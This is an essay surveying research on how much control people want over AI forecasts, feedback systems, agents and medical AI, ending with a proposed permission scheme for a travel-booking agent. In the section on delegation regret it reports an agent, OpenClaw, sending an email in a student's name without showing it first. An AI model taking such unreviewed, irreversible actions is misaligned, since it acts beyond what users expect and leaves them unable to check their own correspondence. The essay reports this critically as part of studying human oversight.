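Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the choice between using a model and predicting alone, with a different task and a preregistered analysis plan. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from the weather, the time of day and the type of day. Rentals averaged 190 bicycles an hour, and the model was off by about 80. Of the participants who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 51.1 per cent chose to use it, compared with 73.9 per cent of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles.

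The increase is close to the one in the second student study. But the 50-bicycle limit is more than half of the model's average error, as was the 10-percentile limit in the earlier task. Bohlen and colleagues confirmed that limited control makes people more willing to use a model, but they did not try a much tighter limit, so they did not establish whether a tiny amount of control is enough. They measured choices and errors but not satisfaction, so they did not retest the finding that people enjoy the process more when they have some control.

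The experiment also compared control with explanation. The model adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so a graph can show each factor's effect, such as how predicted rentals rise with temperature. About half of the participants saw these graphs. Among participants given the choice, 63.9 per cent of those who had seen the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who had not, a difference that chance could easily produce. The graphs did not significantly improve people's predictions either.

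A bank should be careful about concluding that explanations are useless. Participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and Bohlen and colleagues did not check whether they had studied the graphs. The graphs described the model in general rather than individual predictions. People who saw them made slightly smaller errors, and the researchers calculate that reliably detecting an effect of that size would take 1,289 participants.

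Letting people adjust a model's inner workings can worsen both its results and their sense of understanding it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) compared a forecasting program that displayed its components with one that also let people adjust each component separately. Those who could adjust the components reported understanding the model significantly less well, and most of their adjustments to components made the forecasts worse. One charitable interpretation in the paper is that adjusting the components showed people how complicated the model was. It is easier for a loan officer to move a finished score by five points than to decide how much weight to give income relative to payment history.

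### Correcting a system that never learns

A person can also influence a system by marking its mistakes so that it does better next time. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) examined how giving such feedback changes people's opinion of the system. In a "human-in-the-loop" design, a person corrects or guides a system as it works or learns.

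In the first of three experiments, 107 online workers checked three rounds of 30 pictures in which a program had supposedly marked human faces with boxes. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand and kept them 80 per cent accurate in every round. Some participants only had to report whether a picture was marked correctly. Others also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. In each group, the researchers told some participants that the program would update itself from their answers between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds for a fake update. They told the rest that researchers would use the answers for quality control.

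Believing in the updates had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the program was or how much they trusted it. But people who redrew the boxes had a more negative view of how the program changed over the three rounds than people who only judged the pictures. Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that redrawing the boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy. Their earlier study had found both effects, but neither was statistically significant in this larger experiment. They explain the result by saying that people remember an error better after spending time repairing it. The difference in how the two groups saw the program change fits this explanation, but it is small.

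The next two experiments used a task in which part of the feedback was a matter of opinion. A program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to its answer. One group gave no feedback that was supposed to change the program. A second group corrected the program's answers and rated the highlighted words, and a third could also replace those words with better ones. Again, the program never learned from the feedback, and its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy among either the 144 online workers in the second experiment or the 94 computing students in the third. All groups thought the program became more accurate as they went on.

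Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the results differed because one task was more subjective. Drawing a box around a face that the program missed is a chore with one right answer, whereas choosing the most telling words lets people bring the program closer to their own way of thinking. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it, because the tasks also differed in whether people looked at pictures or text, how obvious the errors were, and how many items people had to check. Even people who gave no feedback believed that the text program had improved, so giving subjective feedback cannot have produced that belief. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to an objective or a subjective version of the same task.

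The practical difference may be that this kind of correction takes effect later than the adjustments in the student experiments. An officer who adjusts a score changes the decision on the current applicant, while reporting a bad score for later retraining adds work and leaves that applicant's score unchanged.

### Options or recommendations

Some people would rather not get a recommendation from an AI system at all, even one they can adjust. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked laypeople to judge four designs for expert advice in a health scenario and a finance scenario. The designs came from moral debates over whether an adviser should aim for the best outcome or protect the person's freedom to choose. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They favoured information without a recommendation when the adviser was an AI system, but information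 with a recommendation when it was a human expert.

A customer choosing a mortgage might therefore want a chatbot to set out the costs of each option and a human adviser to recommend one. This would be awkward for banks, since much of the software's strength is in ranking options by predicted outcome. Such a preference also seems to conflict with the student experiments, in which most people chose to combine the model's forecast with their own. But those participants were predicting facts about strangers and knew the model's average error. People's decisions about their own health or savings also depend on what they want, which an adviser may not know.

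Another reason for caution is that people were judging imagined situations. A blog post on the study, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, quotes the researchers as observing that many people use AI agents that make decisions for them, even though survey respondents overwhelmingly preferred autonomy. The passage raises the question of whether designers should follow what people say they want or what they choose. The researchers also cite evidence that people are much more likely to follow advice from a human than from an AI system, but that the gap nearly disappears when the system seems human-like. If presentation can change what people accept, the preference for bare information may not be very stable.

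*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) treats control as something people will trade for other benefits. In its three experiments, 841 participants compared algorithms with human decision-makers in financial and romantic matters. The results gave only limited evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. Participants weighed the control they would lose against what they would gain. On this view, a customer could prefer to decide alone and still hand the decision over if the expected result were good enough.

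### Why control pleases people

Researchers have several explanations for why people like being able to change an answer. People may want real influence because they expect to improve the outcome. They may want to feel in control, whether or not they are. They may have relevant information that the system lacks, so their adjustments make the answer fit the case better. Or they may enjoy taking part and find it dull to watch a machine work. These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different designs. For example, if loan officers only want something to do, a bank could satisfy them without letting them change the score.

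The student experiments are evidence against private knowledge as the main reason, at least in that task. Participants had the same facts as the model, and the instructions told them so. Some may still have thought that their own school years gave them an insight into teenagers that no model could have, but people who wanted to apply such an insight would probably have cared more about the limit on their adjustments. A loan officer who has met the applicant, however, may have important information that the algorithm lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy in such cases, so the officer could have good reason to be dissatisfied with a limit that the participants were happy to accept.

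People were also indifferent to whether they could move a forecast by 2 percentiles or by 10, which fits poorly with a wish for real influence, though that wish may still play some part. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of those had been able to see its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's weaknesses. Some of the 68 were probably just lucky, since each person made only 20 predictions. But people who hope to beat the model have an understandable reason to want to adjust or overrule it.

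The pleasure of taking part is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the people who could not change the model's forecasts in the satisfaction study also had the least to do. But in the first student study, participants who had accepted the model's forecasts unchanged still entered their own estimates, which did not count towards the bonus. Asking them about satisfaction at that point would have helped to separate the effect of activity from that of control. The picture-checking experiment offers some indirect evidence, since people who did more of the work, by redrawing boxes, did not trust the program more. However, Honeycutt and colleagues asked about trust and accuracy rather than enjoyment, and a person can enjoy correcting a program they consider unreliable.

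The remaining explanation is the feeling of control. Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (2025) describes research by the marketing professor Guiyang Xiong and three colleagues, who ran two field experiments and several laboratory studies of AI shopping recommendations. Shoppers who felt that the AI was assisting them rather than determining their choice were more likely to buy and less likely to return what they had bought. Fewer returns suggest that they were also happier with the product, although people keep things for other reasons too. Honeycutt and colleagues describe an experiment with a program that recommends research papers to cite. Users who could adjust its settings judged the same recommendations to be more relevant, so better output cannot explain the higher ratings.

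The best way to test whether people value real influence is to give them a control that does nothing, like a placebo in medicine. If they like it as much as a working control, real influence is not what pleases them. In the hiring experiment by Zysk and colleagues, the priorities that participants set were a dummy control. Participants who set them gave the advice more weight on average, but the difference fell short of the study's threshold for significance. The supposed updates in the picture-checking experiment were also a dummy control, and participants' belief that they had influence made no detectable difference. They may not have been fully convinced, since those who heard about the updates gave an average of only 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly.

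Of the two experiments with dummy controls, one weakly supports the perceived-control explanation and the other found no effect. Neither compared the dummy with a working control or measured satisfaction with the process. To separate the explanations, researchers could give one group a slider that changes the forecast, a second group an identical slider that does not, and a third group a box for entering estimates that they know will not count. If the second group were as satisfied as the first and more satisfied than the third, the feeling of control would be the most likely cause.

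The same uncertainty affects what a company should conclude when its users are satisfied. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, Irlenbusch (2026) describes a large field experiment on privacy settings by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid. Consent forms that gave customers more information and control could lead them to permit more use of their data. Irlenbusch asks whether these customers understood the consequences better or were just reassured by the appearance of control. The question also applies to an officer who is happier with an adjustable score.

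Reassurance of this kind may not last. Honeycutt and colleagues review research on human teams in which people trusted the decision-making more when a leader considered their input, and less when the leader ignored it. They report a similar pattern with software, where users who felt that their feedback led to no meaningful change became more frustrated than if they had no way to give it. A slider with no effect could therefore stop reassuring a bank's officers once they compared their adjustments with the decisions that followed.

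## Setting how much an AI agent or robot may do without asking

In the forecasting experiments, people and a model both contributed to a forecast, which had no further effect until somebody acted on it. Handing over a whole task gives up more control. If a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to arrange a trip to a trade fair, the agent might search, make reservations, pay and write to strangers, and the shopkeeper has to decide which of these steps it may take without asking. Researchers studied the same choice earlier with robots, and their results conflict.

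### Robots that schedule and robots that grasp

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) expected workers to prefer partial control to full control or none. Each of 24 people worked on a mock factory team with a mobile robot and an experimenter playing a human assistant. The team had to fetch and assemble eight kits of Lego parts. The robot could fetch but not build, there were only two places to fetch from, and the team had to finish each kit within 10 minutes of starting to fetch it. A poor division of tasks therefore left people idle.

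Every participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant assigned all the tasks. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot divided up the rest. In the third, the robot assigned all the tasks. The robot's software set the order of the tasks in all three.

The more authority people had over the assignments, the less smoothly the team worked and the less people wanted to work with the robot again. Participants took about five minutes to assign all the tasks and about two to choose their own, while the robot needed 30 seconds. Participants also tended to give themselves too much of the work. Nobody told them during the experiment how long the scheduling and building had taken, so they were not just reacting to reported times, though they could see when they were waiting.

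A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader. People valued the human more overall, but authority over the schedule improved their opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human. The schedules can't explain this, because the same software produced them in both experiments and the human co-leader only pretended to draw them up.

A 2010 conference paper by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, had a less favourable result for automation. The researchers tested a robot arm with ten people who had spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not pick up any of the six test objects unaided. They randomly divided the participants into two groups, which used the arm in weekly sessions for three weeks. One group manually controlled each movement and rotation of the gripper. The other clicked on an object in a camera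 picture, and the arm reached out and grasped it.

Steering the robot arm by hand was less efficient than using the automatic mode, and performance varied more. But the automatic mode did not lead to higher satisfaction, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire on how the device affected users' sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem. Wired's *Quadriplegics Prefer Robot Arms on Manual, not Automatic* (2010) reported that users disliked the automatic arm because it was too easy. Aman Behal, one of the researchers, compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner, which people like to leave running on its own but would find frustrating or boring to supervise.

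The headline overstates what the conference paper found. Each participant used only one of the two modes, so none could say which they preferred, and a study of ten people is too small to detect a modest difference in either direction. The 2012 journal version, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* by Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, also calls the study a small pilot.

In the routing experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), people were more satisfied when an AI system selected their cases, which again favours automation. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI agents, adds that satisfaction and performance improved whether or not people knew the AI was assigning the work.

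The findings may conflict because the three systems took over different parts of the job. The factory robot planned the work while people built with Lego. Hemmer's system chose the cases for people to judge. The robot arm performed the action itself while its user watched. People may be glad to give up the administration around a task but reluctant to give up the task itself, particularly if, like the arm's users, they have few other chances to do it.

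No experiment has isolated this explanation here, and the studies differ in other ways. The Lego builders tried all three arrangements and said whether they would work with the robot again, while the arm's users tried one mode and described its effect on their lives. The builders also had no career at stake. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that real workers might feel devalued when an algorithm tells them what to do, and a worker given the heavy jobs every day for a year would have more reason to object than a laboratory volunteer.

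### Confirming a travel request

*Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a chatbot agent that files business travel requests. One filed the request as soon as it had enough information. The other showed the user the details it had gathered and waited for approval. Employed adults in Germany used the chatbot to request a trip from Hamburg to Munich in the name of a fictional employee, then rated trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness.

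The analysis covered 462 people, 233 with the automatic version and 229 with the version that asked for confirmation. When the researchers tested all five ratings together, the versions differed slightly (p = 0.047). If the version had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 47 times in 1,000. None of the five ratings differed significantly on its own. People who had to approve the request did not report noticeably more autonomy, and people who were spared the extra step did not find the chatbot noticeably easier to use.

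The combined result is fragile because its p-value was close to the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers had removed 20 people with unusual answers, and slightly different exclusions might have changed whether the result was statistically significant. They also ran the two versions in separate phases. Although they invited people to one phase or the other at random, anything else that changed between the phases, such as how quickly the chatbot replied, could have contributed to the difference.

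The lack of a clear difference in the separate ratings is more informative, because with about 230 people in each group, even a medium-sized effect on trust or autonomy would probably have shown up. But the trip was imaginary, so nobody could lose money or end up in the wrong city, and participants had just typed in the details that the chatbot asked them to confirm. A single confirmation may matter more when the agent has made its own choices, such as which flight to book.

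### Editing the plan and approving each step

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants worked with an agent that first wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. One group could edit the plan. A second could check each action before the agent took it, and approve it, comment on it or replace it. A third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone worked through the same six tasks and earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

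Neither editing the agent's plans nor checking its actions significantly changed how much people said they trusted it. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions increased effort. On average, the extra work did little to improve accuracy, although results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Agent's original plan | Correct results with no involvement | Correct results with involvement in both stages |
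|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 95% | 82% |
| Book a return flight | Correct | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 56% |

Many of these differences could be due to chance, but three have a clear explanation. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step and the agent would carry out only one of them, so people could improve the result only if they could edit the plan. In the Japan trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often selected an itinerary that did not match the request, and people who checked its actions could catch this. In the alarm task, nothing needed fixing, and people who edited the plan made the results worse.

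Involvement did not help people tell good plans from bad ones, though He and colleagues had hoped it would do this too. About 80 to 97 per cent of participants who could not edit the plans said they trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. The plans looked plausible, and being able to change them did not make people noticeably more suspicious.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations older than the models of late 2026. A better model would presumably write fewer flawed plans, so users would have fewer errors to correct and would be more likely to make a good plan worse. That would strengthen the case for leaving routine planning to the agent and asking people to check the choices it is likely to get wrong, such as the itinerary.

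### What people say they would hand over

Surveys can cover many more tasks than experiments because nobody has to build an agent that performs them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) showed short descriptions of tasks that an agent might perform to 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each area of life, such as travel, health and personal finance. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.43 for a team of a human and an AI, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.02 for an AI agent alone.

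Trust was therefore clearly higher when a person worked with the AI than when the AI worked alone, but practically the same as when the person worked alone. A company that wants customers to trust its AI service could take this as a reason to keep staff involved, but it does not show that people trust a partnership more than they trust a competent human.

People wanted the most automation for travel, with an average rating of 2.40 on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). They wanted the least for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51. Even for travel, only 21 per cent of answers favoured handing over the entire task. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling also wanted somewhat less of it, which fits the idea that the robot arm's users missed doing things for themselves.

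Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. One respondent wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any. The researchers describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person makes the final commitment. Yet only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly said the person should have review, approval or a final say. Other respondents may have assumed this, since the question did not mention approval, but the figure is too low to show that most people want a confirmation step. All of the answers concern imagined agents, and people who ask for approval rights in a survey may soon tire of using them.

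People can trust a system a good deal and still want to check it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study of 56 people at a technical university in Milan, most of them computer science students. Each watched seven short videos, answered a question about the order of events, and saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system. They then rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, if a similar video needed summarising, they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully.

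| Trust rating | Reject | Verify | Delegate fully | Share delegating fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 88 | 84 | 3 | 2% |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 | 42% |

People chose to keep control in 172 (79.3 per cent) of the 217 trials in which they rated their trust in the AI at 3 or 4. Those 172 include 26 trials in which they rated their trust at 3 but rejected the AI's help altogether. People were much more willing to delegate fully when they trusted the AI more, with the share rising from 12 per cent at a rating of 3 to 42 per cent at 4. But most people still intended to verify, even at the highest rating.

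Participants said whether they intended to check a summary but never had to watch the video to do so, so the study probably overstates how much checking would take place. They also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, beyond what changes in their trust could explain. They may have grown used to the system or become tired. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what people do, including which parts of a task they hand over, what they inspect afterwards and when they take back control. Such records would be a better guide to setting permissions than trust ratings or stated intentions.

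A delegator's satisfaction does not show that the agent did good work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who felt more comfortable delegating before they began were later more satisfied with their use of AI and much more confident in the output, but graders did not find their work any more complete or valid. Some people were unhappy about having to delegate. The participant least comfortable with delegating, a designer who lacked the expertise for the task, disliked having to rely on the AI's judgement. An "approve" button gives someone in that position little control, because they can't tell whether the proposal is any good.

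### Regretting a task done well

A person can object to an action they had not authorised an agent to take, even if they find no fault with the result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this delegation regret. They observed it among 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. The students carried out five tasks and rated each from 1 to 5.

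| Task | Success | Trust | Wish that the agent would ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as a problem. One of them said the agent should have stopped for a review even though the student had told it to send the email once it was written. In everyday speech, "write to my professor and send it" apparently still allows for a final review, which an agent would miss by taking the instruction literally.

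The students wanted to approve an email before the agent sent it, but had little wish for the agent to ask first when it identified a file to submit for a grade, even though submitting the wrong file would have been worse than sending an awkward email. In the file task, the agent only told them which file seemed right, and they could still check it before submitting. An email goes to another person and cannot be taken back. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that these two features together, rather than high stakes alone, made students want to approve the action.

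Several weaknesses limit this conclusion. The email task differed from the others in many respects, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so the students may have been uneasy partly because of its quality. In a better experiment, agents would write identical emails, with some showing a preview and others sending immediately. The experiment could also compare messages to the user's own inbox with messages to a professor, to separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of other people seeing it.

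Small surprises also bothered the students. In the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 remarked that the agent had saved a file without telling them. A message such as "I saved the schedule in this folder" might have been enough, without asking them to approve the file in advance. An agent can therefore sometimes report an action afterwards instead of asking permission, provided the user can easily undo it.

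Confirmation made little difference with the German travel chatbot but seemed very important to the students. The chatbot filed a structured request containing facts the user had just supplied, while the email was in the agent's own words and carried the student's name. The methods also encouraged different answers. The German participants never learned that another version existed, whereas the researchers asked the students directly whether they wanted the agent to ask first. A direct question will draw more demands for approval than a general rating of autonomy.

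### When asking does more harm than good

If an agent asks whenever it is in doubt, each request takes time, and people who receive many requests may start approving them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. The experiments above were too short to measure it, since a session lasted under an hour or involved a single confirmation, but the added workload that He and colleagues found gives some reason to expect it. Pochampally and colleagues warn that people will similarly ignore activity logs that contain too much detail.

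They also mention a principle from the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, that an agent should weigh the expected cost of acting against that of deferring to the user. In a simple form, the agent should ask when

p × d × L > c

where:

- p is the chance that the person would reject the action if they understood it.
- d is the chance that they notice the problem when the agent asks.
- L is the loss if the unwanted action goes ahead, after any refund or repair.
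- c is the cost of asking, including the person's time and any harm from the delay.

Suppose the shopkeeper's agent is about to buy a non-refundable ticket for €600. There is a 5 per cent chance that something is wrong with the ticket, and the shopkeeper, if asked, would notice 80 per cent of such problems. Asking therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.80 × €600 = €24. If reading the request takes €1 worth of the shopkeeper's time, the agent should ask. A search with the wrong date is easy to repeat, so the agent should search without asking.

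Suppose the agent also asks permission for each of 30 searches. The shopkeeper gets into the habit of pressing "yes" and notices only 20 per cent of the problems with the ticket. Asking about the ticket now prevents an expected loss of only €6, while the 31 requests cost €31. The shopkeeper would have been €25 better off with an agent that never asked, and €48 better off with one that asked only about the ticket. These numbers are invented to illustrate how unimportant requests can make the important one less effective.

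The loss L is not always financial. If an agent sends a good letter to a supplier in the shopkeeper's name, the shopkeeper may still resent not having seen it, as the students did. A designer who counts only errors will therefore have the agent ask too seldom before sending messages. People also differ in what they mind, so a scheme has to let them change the settings for each kind of action. But Pochampally and colleagues expect people facing a very complicated menu to settle for rules that are much too loose or much too strict, so the scheme can't offer too many settings.

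### A permission scheme for a travel agent

In the trade fair example, the shopkeeper has told the agent to find a flight and two nights in a hotel for no more than €900 in total. A reasonable starting scheme might look like this.

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and hotels, compare prices, read the dates in the calendar | Runs freely | It commits the shopkeeper to nothing, and a mistake is cheap to correct |
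| Save a draft itinerary | Runs freely, with a note saying where it is | The shopkeeper can delete it, but may dislike finding an unexplained file |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation, within the budget | Runs freely, with a notice of the cancellation deadline | Waiting could lose the room, and the shopkeeper can still cancel |
| Buy a ticket or a room without a refund | Needs confirmation | The money is gone if the date or airport is wrong |
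| Send a message to the hotel, the fair or a customer | Needs confirmation of the exact text | Other people will read it as the shopkeeper's own words |
| Give passport details to a new company | Needs confirmation of the recipient and purpose | Nobody can reliably take the information back |
| Exceed the budget, or change the dates of the trip | Stays with the shopkeeper | The choice depends on what the trip is worth and what else is happening that week |
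| Sign a visa declaration | Stays with the shopkeeper | The shopkeeper has to vouch for the answers |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Stays with the shopkeeper | Otherwise the other limits would mean nothing |

The scheme sorts actions by their effects, so the same agent can have great freedom in one part of the trip and none in another. This follows the evidence from the students, whose trust varied with the task. Like other standing rules, the scheme is easy to explain, for example as "the agent never pays for anything non-refundable without asking".

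The agent should ask for confirmation once, for the flight and hotel together, just before it commits the money. If it asked separately, the shopkeeper might approve a cheap flight and then discover that the only hotel left is 40 kilometres away. The screen should show the travellers' names, dates, airports, total price and cancellation terms. Above all, it should show where the proposal departs from the instructions, for example: "You asked to arrive before 20:00. This flight lands at 23:40." The participants who planned the trip to Japan had to find such mismatches themselves by comparing the itinerary with the request, and most still ended up with a wrong result.

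The agent also needs instructions for when the shopkeeper doesn't answer. For a non-refundable purchase, it should wait and, if possible, hold the fare. But if the airline cancels the return flight while the shopkeeper is asleep, the remaining seats may be gone by morning. The shopkeeper can prepare for this with a standing rule that the agent may book a refundable replacement for up to €200 but must report it at once. The rule should be narrow enough that the shopkeeper would rarely object to what the agent does under it.

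After several trips, the shopkeeper may want to be asked less often. It makes sense to relax the rules for one kind of action at a time, since an agent that books hotels well has not shown that it writes good letters to customers. A short run of successes is also weaker evidence than it feels, because an agent that gets one booking in ten wrong will still get 20 in a row right about 12 per cent of the time. The shopkeeper could start by letting the agent buy non-refundable train tickets under €50 on a familiar route, where a mistake would be annoying but affordable, and still require it to ask before booking flights.

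## Keeping a human involved for those the decision affects

The shopkeeper can change what the travel agent is allowed to do, but a patient whose hospital uses software to read scans has no such control, and neither does a job applicant whose CV a program ranks. The organisation has already decided how much a person will contribute to the decision, and those affected judge the arrangement from outside, often knowing little about it.

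In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 1,737 people in June 2026, 81 per cent said a healthcare provider should tell them if AI is making a diagnosis, and the same share said so for analysing scans. Only 56 per cent wanted to be told about AI that schedules appointments.

### Choosing between two visits to a clinic

Asking people whether they want a doctor involved is a poor way to learn how much they want it, because they can say yes without giving up anything else. A conjoint experiment instead makes people choose between complete alternatives that differ in several features at once. The researchers set each feature at random, so they can calculate how much it changes people's choices without asking which features matter.

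In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 3,000 American adults in December 2024. Participants imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At the clinic, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI system would make an initial diagnosis. Each participant chose one visit from each of six pairs and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. All visits cost the same.

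| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician is present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
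| AI learned from data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious hospital | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

The paper reports the first result as people being 18.4 per cent more likely to choose a visit with a clinician, as does the University of Michigan's press release, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. But the figure is a difference between two probabilities, so the unit is percentage points. Because participants picked one visit from every pair, the average visit had a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. About half the visits included a clinician, so people must have chosen roughly 59 per cent of those and 41 per cent of the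 rest, a relative increase of about 45 per cent.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most. This is true over the full range they tested, but the 32.5-point gap is between the best system and one worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly install. Moving from a system that matches a general practitioner to one that beats a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than involving a clinician does. A hospital with fairly good software might therefore please more patients by involving a clinician than by buying better software.

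That calculation is weak because each figure is an average over all the other features. Having a clinician involved could matter a great deal when the AI is poor and hardly at all when it is excellent, and the published averages do not show whether this happened.

Participants were also told only that a clinician would be "present during the visit", not that the clinician would check the diagnosis or could change it. Some may have assumed this, while others may just have wanted to show the rash to a person. Because every visit used AI, the experiment could not show whether people would have preferred a clinician working without it.

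### Two polls that seem to disagree

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 per cent preferred to rely on both AI and a human, 14 per cent on a human alone and 3 per cent on AI alone.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, takes this as a sign of how little people trust AI. A more generous interpretation is that some respondents may have chosen the combination purely for accuracy, because they expected two readers to catch more than one. They were told that the AI was more accurate than a human, but not that it was more accurate than an AI and a human together. The poll also attached no drawback to including a human, such as a bigger bill or another week of waiting, so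 we can't tell from the 81 per cent how many people would give anything up to have one.

A survey from November 2025 looks much less favourable to combinations. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 American adults which approach they would trust most if they needed a complex diagnosis:

| Approach | Share who trusted it most |
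|---|---|
| The doctor decides from their own expertise alone | 62.8% |
| The doctor makes a diagnosis, then uses AI to confirm it | 26.7% |
| AI makes a diagnosis, then the doctor reviews it | 7.8% |
| No preference or don't know | 2.7% |

Here only about a third chose any combination, most likely because Kirchberger did not describe the AI as accurate, so people had to estimate its accuracy themselves. A complex diagnosis also involves more than reading a scan. Differences between the samples may have contributed, since Kirchberger used a commercial online panel in which nearly two-thirds of the respondents were men and only 23 people were under 30. The exact shares are therefore uncertain. Respondents favoured the doctor going first over the other combined approach by more than three to one, and this ratio is more reliable because the same people compared both approaches in the same question.

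This may be because about 81 per cent of the respondents were also very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely on AI without questioning it. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis seems less likely to do that.

### Does a doctor with AI count for as much as a doctor?

If people trust doctors more than AI, they could trust the two together as much as a doctor alone, or less than a doctor but more than AI. The best-known early work on this is *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence* (2019), a series of studies by the marketing researchers Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reports, from what appear to be the same studies, that people were less willing to book an appointment for a diagnosis by a machine and would pay significantly more for a human provider.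 However, they accepted AI that only supported the doctor about as readily as a doctor alone.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues review several in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026). Some found no loss of trust when a doctor used AI, while others found that people considered such a doctor less competent, empathetic or trustworthy. There is also some evidence that people trust a doctor alone most, a doctor using AI less, and AI alone least.

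Schaffernak and colleagues suspected that the results depended on what the AI did for the doctor, and tested this in two experiments in Germany. Participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor, including a diabetes screening and an emergency with a detached retina. The doctor worked without AI, with AI that highlighted features in the images of the eye, or with AI that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final diagnosis.

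In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the decision was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Only the suggested diagnosis made a significant difference. In their comments, several participants said they would prefer the doctor to form an opinion before looking at the AI's output, so the second experiment, with 570 people, also varied the order.

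| How the doctor worked | Trust in the decision | Feeling that the provider ignores what is unique about the patient | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.17 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Saw highlighted features together with the images | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Judged the images, then saw highlighted features | 5.54 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Saw a suggested diagnosis together with the images | 4.87 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
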